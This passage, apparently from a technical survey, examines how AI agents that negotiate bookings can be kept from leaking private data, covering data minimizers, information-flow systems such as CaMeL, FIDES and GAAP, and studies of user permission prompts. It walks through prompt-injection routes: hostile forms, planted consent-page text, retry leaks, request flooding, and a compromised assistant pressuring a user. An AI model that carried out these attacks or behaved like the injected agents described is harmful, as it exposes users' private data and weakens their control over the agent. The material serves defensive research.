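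The value of *N* comes from the tool's own description of its form. Ideally, the description states the minimum that each field needs. If it doesn't, the system treats required fields as necessary and optional fields as unnecessary. A dishonest company could therefore reduce the measured penalty for a disclosure to zero by marking the field as required.

*ToolMinimize* has some protection against this. It applies its own rules to required fields for common tools, so it reduces a weather query to a city regardless of what is on the form. A general rule also makes the most sensitive details in free text less specific. Finally, it flags any form that marks every field as necessary, but a company could avoid the flag by leaving one harmless field optional.

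The system still reduced the privacy cost by 79.0% on 25 real forms that lacked the extra descriptions, compared with 81.2% to 92.0% in its live tests of three models. The fallback therefore works reasonably well on ordinary forms. These results don't show how well it would work on a form designed to extract data, and the paper leaves prompt injection out of its threat model.

Dishonest tools are a realistic concern. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent software. It also cites an audit of 42,447 add-ons, of which 26.1% had at least one security vulnerability.

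A safer design lets the form narrow the release but never widen it. If *F*(*a*) is the set of fields that the company's form requests, the agent may send at most

*M*(*t*, *U*, *d*) ∩ *F*(*a*)

This relaxes strict noninterference, since the company can influence the result, but only by removing fields from it. A field outside the minimized set stays outside regardless of what is on the form. If the form requires such a field, the booking stops unless the system makes an exception request, which deliberately breaches the condition.

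### Memory shared between model calls

A developer can easily break the separation between the minimizer's prompt and the conversational agent's by accident. They might call the minimizer from within the agent's conversation, or use a service that adds remembered facts to every prompt.

Telling the model which text to distrust doesn't restore the separation because, as *AgentSecBench* (2026) notes, the model's output still depends on all the text it receives.

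Garby and colleagues make the distinction precise with two operations on a conversation. "Fork" makes a temporary copy for a side task and discards it afterwards, and "clear" empties the conversation. A fork alone would stop the minimizer's work from affecting the main conversation, but it would not isolate the minimizer. The copy still contains everything the travel company has written, so the minimizer needs a fork followed by a clear.

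A fresh conversation doesn't help either if one of its inputs carries content from the old one. Shim and colleagues use a separate model call to decide whether an agent may send a message. The call receives only the protected records and the proposed message, and returns "safe" or "blocked". They attribute part of their system's low leakage to this narrow task. But as with any guard on outgoing messages, its input includes text that the counterparty may have influenced.

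Retries can also leak information. Garby and colleagues found such a leak in CaMeL, a well-known defence against prompt injection. CaMeL checks each attempt at a task, but not the loop that starts a new attempt after a failure. Whether an attempt fails can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

An adversary could also influence a minimizer through error messages. Suppose a booking fails with the error "medical clearance missing", and the system adds that error to the task description before running the minimizer again. The travel company has then written part of the minimizer's prompt. Even if the system removed the error text, the company could still trigger another run, with another chance of a mistaken release. The system should therefore reuse the first minimized set after a failure.

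### Tracking where text came from

Tracking all these routes by hand would be difficult. Information-flow control tracks them automatically by labeling each piece of data and carrying the label along whenever the system copies or combines data. CaMeL applies this to agents, as does FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft.

CaMeL and FIDES build on what Garby and colleagues call the dual-LLM pattern and credit to Simon Willison. One model plans the work and calls tools without reading untrusted text directly, and a second reads that text but can't call tools. In CaMeL, the planning model writes a program from the user's request, and an interpreter runs it while tracking labels. FIDES instead lets the planner choose one step at a time.

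Suppose the user asks a FIDES agent to find the hotel in Ana's email and message its name to a friend.

1. The agent calls a tool that reads the email. Because an outsider wrote the text, FIDES labels it untrusted and stores it in a variable. The planner sees only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the second model to extract the hotel's name. The answer goes into another variable, also labelled untrusted.
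3. The planner asks to send the contents of that variable to the friend. Before anything goes out, an ordinary program checks the labels against a policy.

If the email also contained an instruction to send the medication list to the hotel, the planner would never receive that instruction. The second model might return the wrong text in response, but it can't read the list or send anything.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first permits an important action only if no untrusted text influenced it. The second permits data to go only to people authorized by its label to read it. They point out that the first policy alone gives a form of robust declassification, because private data can then leave only through decisions that no attacker influenced.

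### What the labels guarantee

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. The agent can't copy a secret directly to somewhere an attacker can see it, but its choice of actions may still reveal something about the secret. If it contacts a specialist medical insurer only after reading the medication list, the insurer can guess why. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading private data.

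Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL as fully enforcing two properties, that an agent's actions come from the user's instructions and that data goes only where it should. But Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL lacks a proof covering the programs its planner writes, and they give an example of a leak. A program starts with the assumption that a bank customer is rich and drops it only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, that step never runs, so CaMeL never marks the assumption as secret, and the program can send an email revealing that the customer is rich. Such leaks are an old problem in computer security and a good reason to prefer a system with such a proof where one exists.

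Garby and colleagues built their own system around such a proof, which a computer has checked. It shows that, whatever the attacker writes, secrets can't affect public outputs except by influencing whether the program finishes. The proof covers the program that calls the model, not the quality of the model's decisions.

That limit is important for minimizers. Qu and colleagues define a further property, judgment integrity, for decisions that require reading untrusted data. Let *J*(*q*, *d*) be the agent's decision on request *q* after reading data *d*, and let *δ* be added text that doesn't change the correct answer. The decision should stay the same:

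*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

A minimizer's decision about relevance is a judgment of this kind, and Qu and colleagues find that CaMeL does not protect such judgments. If a label shows that hostile text was in the minimizer's prompt, a policy can reject the result, but the label can't make the judgment correct.

FIDES has an optional exemption that would be risky for a minimizer. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer derived from untrusted text, on the grounds that one bit is too small to carry an injected instruction. The exemption is sensible for a planner that only needs to know whether an email contains a meeting request, but in a minimizer a single yes can release the medication list.

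### What tracking costs

Strict policies stop attacks but also block legitimate work, mainly when the agent must read untrusted content before it can know what to do next. Costa and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
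| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Share of tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

With the policies on, no real injection succeeded against any of the agents. FIDES recovered much of the lost work in three of the four settings. Many of the remaining failures in banking were intentional, because the tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent. In travel, FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent, largely because GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the score there rose from 41% to 68%.

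CaMeL's policies themselves still reduce task completion, even with better models. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. With GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% of the tasks without policy checks and 37.5% with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 70.8% without the checks and 37.5% with them.

Their own agent completed 75% of the same tasks with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. Part of the improvement comes from endorsement, which lets the agent decide to trust certain values if it writes that decision into its program before it sees any outside data. Without endorsement, completion fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. There were only 16 tasks, so these percentages have wide margins of error.

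Negotiating a booking resembles the difficult banking tasks, because the user's agent has to respond to whatever the travel company offers. The minimizer is much easier to fit into an information-flow system, because it runs before the negotiation and most of what it needs is already in the user's request and the vault. A designer could therefore use labels to control what enters the minimizer's prompt without applying the same restrictions to the negotiation.

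### The conditions in three systems

In the table below, "enforced" means the design maintains the condition, "assumed" means its designers take it for granted, and "absent" means neither. FIDES has no minimizer, so its entries refer to any decision to send private data out.

| Condition | AirGapAgent | Dual firewall | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counterparty's messages don't reach the release decision | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced by policy |
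| Only the user determines the task | Assumed | Assumed for the choice of domain | Assumed |
| Hostile text in one record can't affect the release of another | Assumed | Assumed | Enforced if the labels are correct |
| The counterparty can't influence which records the system considers | Enforced | Absent | Enforced only for actions the policy covers |
| The adversary can't shape the directive, rules or policies | Assumed | Assumed, including for the logs | Assumed |
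| A company's form can't widen the release | Enforced, as the minimizer reads no forms | Enforced, as the data firewall reads no forms | Assumed, as it trusts tool descriptions |
| The release decision shares no unlabelled memory with the conversation | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced |

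## Requests for more data during the task

A counterparty can have a good reason to ask for a field that the minimizer withheld. Bagdasarian and colleagues give the example of a doctor's office that needs to know about a patient's lifestyle, which the task description didn't mention. The minimizer couldn't predict the question, and an agent that holds only the minimized set can't answer it.

Ordinary selection errors have the same effect, because the minimizer sometimes withholds a field that the task needs. An honest company that didn't get an answer would presumably ask again.

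Companies that want more data than a task needs will also request it. In *SovereignPA-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark for personal agents, excessive data requests in forms lowered the agents' success rate by 14 percentage points, the largest effect of any pressure tested. Whenever such a form marked an unneeded field as required, a system that blocks such fields would face an exception request, which is a request for data outside the minimized set.

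### How AirGapAgent handles an exception

AirGapAgent's design sends these requests to the user. Either the agent or the counterparty can ask, and the user judges whether the request is benign. Approval changes the privacy directive for one field. Suppose *q* asks for a field *u* outside the minimized set. Under the original directive *d*,

*A*<sub>gap</sub>(*q*, *t*, *U*) = ∅

Under the directive *d* + *u*, which adds permission to share that field,

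*A*<sub>gap</sub>(*q*, *t*, *U*) = *u*

Bagdasarian and colleagues leave broader permissions, such as one for all health information, to future work. None of their experiments included exception requests, so the published privacy scores apply to a system that never grants any.

Exceptions deliberately give up noninterference. Let *E*(*a*) be the fields that someone approves after the adversary has written *a*. The agent can now obtain

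*U*<sub>min</sub> ∪ *E*(*a*)

and the second part depends on the adversary's words. The travel company's agent couldn't tell the minimizer its story about the airline and the medicines, but it can tell the story to whoever decides on exceptions.

### An honest request and a hostile one that look the same

Suppose two travellers each ask an agent to book a trip to Lisbon. The first carries injections, and the airline needs to review a list of medicines. The second traveller's airline has no such rule, but the travel company claims it does. Both travel companies send the same message, and every check the decider can run gives the same result in both cases.

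Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that no decider can handle both cases well. They divide what the decider observes into verified evidence and unverified information. In this example, each part is the same in both cases, so we can call the whole observation *o* and the probability that the decider releases the list after observing it *p*.

The decision depends only on *o*, so *p* is the same in both cases. The chance of wrongly releasing the list in the hostile case is *p*, and the chance of wrongly refusing it in the honest case is 1 − *p*, so the two add up to 1.

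If the decider releases the list 30% of the time, 30% of these attacks succeed and 70% of the matching honest requests fail. Cutting successful attacks to 5% would make 95% of the honest requests fail. The two error rates add up to 100%, so at least one is always 50% or more. A decider that always responds to the same observation in the same way gets one of the two cases wrong every time.

This limits how much training can help a minimizer that reads unverifiable claims, and a careful person with the same information would face the same limit.

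### Choosing which error to risk

The theorem doesn't determine which error is worse. A simple cost rule, the author's own and not part of the paper, can help with that choice. Among requests that look the same, let *h* be the share that are hostile. Let *L* be the cost of releasing the field to an attacker and *R* the cost of refusing an honest request. The average cost per request is

*p* × *h* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *h*) × *R*

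For a fixed *h*, this is a straight line in *p*, so the lowest cost comes from always releasing or always refusing. Releasing is cheaper when

*h* < *R* / (*L* + *R*)

Suppose leaking the medication list is 19 times as bad as a failed booking. The decider should then release the list only if fewer than 5% of such requests are hostile. If 100 of 1,000 requests are hostile, always refusing does as much harm as 900 failed bookings, always releasing does as much as 1,900, and releasing 30% of the time does as much as 1,200.

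Nobody knows the hostile share *h* exactly, and it can change. Once attackers learn that a certain kind of request works, they will copy it, and *h* will rise. A low current *h* is therefore a weak reason to release sensitive data on an unverified claim.

### What verification can change

The theorem applies only where the decider can't distinguish an honest case from a hostile one. Some deployments may have no such pair of cases, depending on what the decider can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. The theorem takes the norm as given, so it can't settle whether an airline should know what medicines someone takes at all.

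Verification can make the two observations differ. If a trusted source correctly reports that the airline has no such rule, the theorem no longer applies to them. However, each kind of verification covers only some claims, and an attacker can keep inventing new ones. A corollary shows that if every available method of verification leaves at least one indistinguishable pair, the trade-off remains whichever method the designer chooses.

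### The agent, a second run or a fixed rule

The agent that talks to the counterparty is a poor choice to decide on requests for more data, because it has read the counterparty's story and such agents have accepted forged consent. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested a related decision, whether a browser agent would approve or reject access on a consent page. In all 30 runs without a defence, text planted on a page led Claude Haiku 4.5 to approve access that its task had never named. One version of the consent page included an instruction to review the details before approving, but this prevented none of the unauthorized approvals.

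A fixed rule did much better. It compared each request with a scope declared beforehand, and it stopped all 30 attacks while letting every authorized run finish. But the doctor's office needs an exception because nobody listed its question in advance. Rules are more useful for forbidding some exceptions, such as releasing a social security number during a hotel booking.

Rerunning the minimizer doesn't solve the problem either. If it reads the counterparty's reason for requesting more data, the counterparty could persuade it; otherwise it would learn nothing new about the task, and its answer would change only by chance.

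A separate model can still help sort requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed 18 scripted assistant actions. It saw the user's task and a neutral description of each action, but none of the assistant's dialogue. It referred to the user all seven actions that went beyond the task and three of the 11 that the task required. The test had no attacker, and the user still had to make the final decision on the flagged actions.

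### Checks outside the conversation

An agent trying to verify a claim can ask the wrong party. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) recounts examples from an earlier two-week security exercise. Two agents rightly distrusted an email, but then tried to verify their owner's identity through an account that might have been compromised. Another agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset, and both times the stranger who had requested the reset confirmed it.

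Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval adds protection only if a compromised agent can't produce it and it covers exactly the action that follows. They compare this with European payment rules, which tie an approval code to the amount and payee that the customer sees. In the Lisbon booking, this would mean a single-use approval for one field and one recipient.

The system must also check the claim that matters. In this example the false claim is about the airline, so the system would have to consult the airline's own conditions, using an address that didn't come from the travel company. A signed message can prove that the request came from the travel company, but that was never in doubt. If the company instead claims that the user has already consented, the system should ask the user through a separate channel.

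### How people answer permission requests

In some ways, the user is the natural person to decide whether to share more data. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024) points out that privacy preferences vary between people, so no general norm can fully replace the user's own view. Users may also know things the agent doesn't, such as what the same airline asked for last year, and they can phone the airline to check a request.

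People often approve access that their task doesn't need. Yan's main study had 113 participants without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. The assistant asked to read recent bank transactions, supposedly to help with the trip budget, and also to read private messages. Neither was part of the assigned task.

| When participants saw a prompt | Approved reading bank transactions | Approved reading private messages |
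|---|---|---|
| For every action | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| For actions that a model had flagged | 40.9% | 43.2% |
| When their own standing rule was "ask" | 65.2% | 73.9% |

The last row leaves out people who had set their rule for private data to "never" or "allow". When they are included, the assistant got access to the transactions for 48.6% of that group and to the messages for 54.3%. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so the standing rules decided little in advance.

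The prompts described each action neutrally, and nobody pressed the participants to agree. A hostile counterparty might get more people to agree, although people may also be more careful with a real bank account.

Frequent prompts make careful review less likely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

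In a controlled study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. But the decline within sessions is a good reason to keep exception requests rare.

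Users approve plans less readily than commands. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, perhaps because a plan is a more substantial decision. Users might give exception requests similar attention if they saw them only occasionally.

Repeated approval is also a poor basis for a lasting permission. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A system that treated their approvals as preferences would base lasting permissions on fatigue. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. Users had let actions proceed automatically in 80 of those 105 reports, and the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear in 31.

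### Who writes the prompt

A user's decision also depends on what the prompt shows. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four kinds of prompt. In one scenario, a user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to build the report from raw invoice rows. The agent then asks to send the file to the approved auditor, and the request looks normal because the file has an innocent name.

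| What the prompt contained | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall consequence stated and linked to evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

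The rates of wrongly approving and wrongly refusing add up to 63.3% with the short description and 38.3% with the last prompt. The total would be 100% if reviewers couldn't tell the two kinds of action apart at all, so the extra evidence helped them tell the difference. Most of the improvement came from providing more facts. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance.

The evidence in these prompts was meant to come from a trusted monitor that records what the agent does without relying on the agent's account. The study assumed the monitor was right. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so some violations would never have appeared on the user's screen.

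Kodathala and colleagues compared prompts written by the agent with prompts generated by trusted code from the action itself. Fifteen language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the trusted one. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No humans took part, so these results aren't evidence about people.

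Accurate wording doesn't stop an attacker from asking repeatedly. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a human approver and found that flooding it with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against their full design. A system should limit how often a counterparty can request an exception and make each refusal last for the rest of the task.

The agent can also apply pressure in its ordinary conversation with the user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes a user who refused to let a company publish their message. An assistant that had read only the company's normal text helped write the refusal, but one influenced by the company's planted text suggested a narrower form of attribution and argued that this form wouldn't need the director's approval, so the user had to refuse again.

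People may not recognize this kind of influence. Hossain and colleagues cite *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study with 303 participants, which showed that people rarely notice when a compromised agent deceives them. The study also found that effective warnings interrupt the user's work and are easy to verify.

AirGapAgent lets the counterparty ask the user directly, so a hostile company can write its own prompt. It would be safer for trusted code to write the prompt. For the Lisbon booking, the prompt could name the medication list and the travel company, include the user's original request, and add that the company's claim about the airline is unverified.

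### GAAP and stored permissions

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy). GAAP asks the user about each new combination of data item and recipient, instead of having a minimizer judge relevance. It then remembers the answer and enforces it.

Suppose the user's agent believes the airline story and tries to send the medication list.

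1. The agent's model writes a plan, a short program that refers to the list by name without containing the medicines themselves.
2. GAAP runs the plan. It labels the list and anything derived from it, so the data stays identifiable if the agent copies it into a message.
3. Before anything goes to the travel company, GAAP looks for a stored permission that covers this item and this recipient.
4. If it finds none, it pauses and asks the user. It saves the answer unless the user allows the disclosure just once.

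GAAP also logs past disclosures. If the airline already has the user's passport number, a booking confirmation from the airline may contain it. GAAP therefore checks for permission to share the passport number before the agent forwards the confirmation to a friend.

The system guarantees that an attacker learns no private data except what the user has authorized. This holds even if the attacker controls the model's output and some of the outside services. The company that runs the model counts as a recipient too, so the model can't read the medicines without permission. The guarantee doesn't cover private data that the user types directly into a request. It also doesn't prevent harmful actions that disclose no private data, such as booking the wrong flight.

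Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks on 20 tasks, and none succeeded against GAAP. They also tested a defence that used a language model to judge each action, and another, Conseca, that had an isolated language model write a policy from trusted information. Five of the seven attacks succeeded on at least some tasks against each of these defences.

On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often need unexpected steps, GAAP did about 10% worse than an unprotected agent. Across two benchmarks, it took an average of 188 seconds per task, compared with 28 seconds without protection.

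GAAP also asks the user more questions than Conseca, whose model settles more cases by itself. Over 100 tasks, GAAP averaged 1.5 requests per task, compared with 0.2 for Conseca. Without stored permissions, GAAP would have averaged 3.8. At 1.5 requests per task, someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would have to answer about 30 prompts a day.

The wording of those prompts depends on descriptions of each tool, which users or a trusted public source should check. With a good description, GAAP can request permission to send one named file to one email address. Without one, it would have to request permission to share the entire file system with everyone the email service can reach.

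The researchers used predefined permissions to answer GAAP's permission requests where they could and handled the rest by hand. In the two outside benchmarks, they assumed that the user approved everything. The attack results therefore show that GAAP enforces permissions, but the tests didn't measure whether users would grant the right ones.

A stored permission is also less specific than contextual integrity requires. It specifies the information and the recipient but not the purpose or conditions of the disclosure. If the user lets the agent send a passport number to the travel company to issue a ticket, the agent can send it again next month while comparing hotels, without asking. Choosing "just once" avoids this but leads to more prompts.

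GAAP can't determine whether the airline needs the medication list. If the user believes the story and approves, GAAP will send the list without breaking its guarantee.
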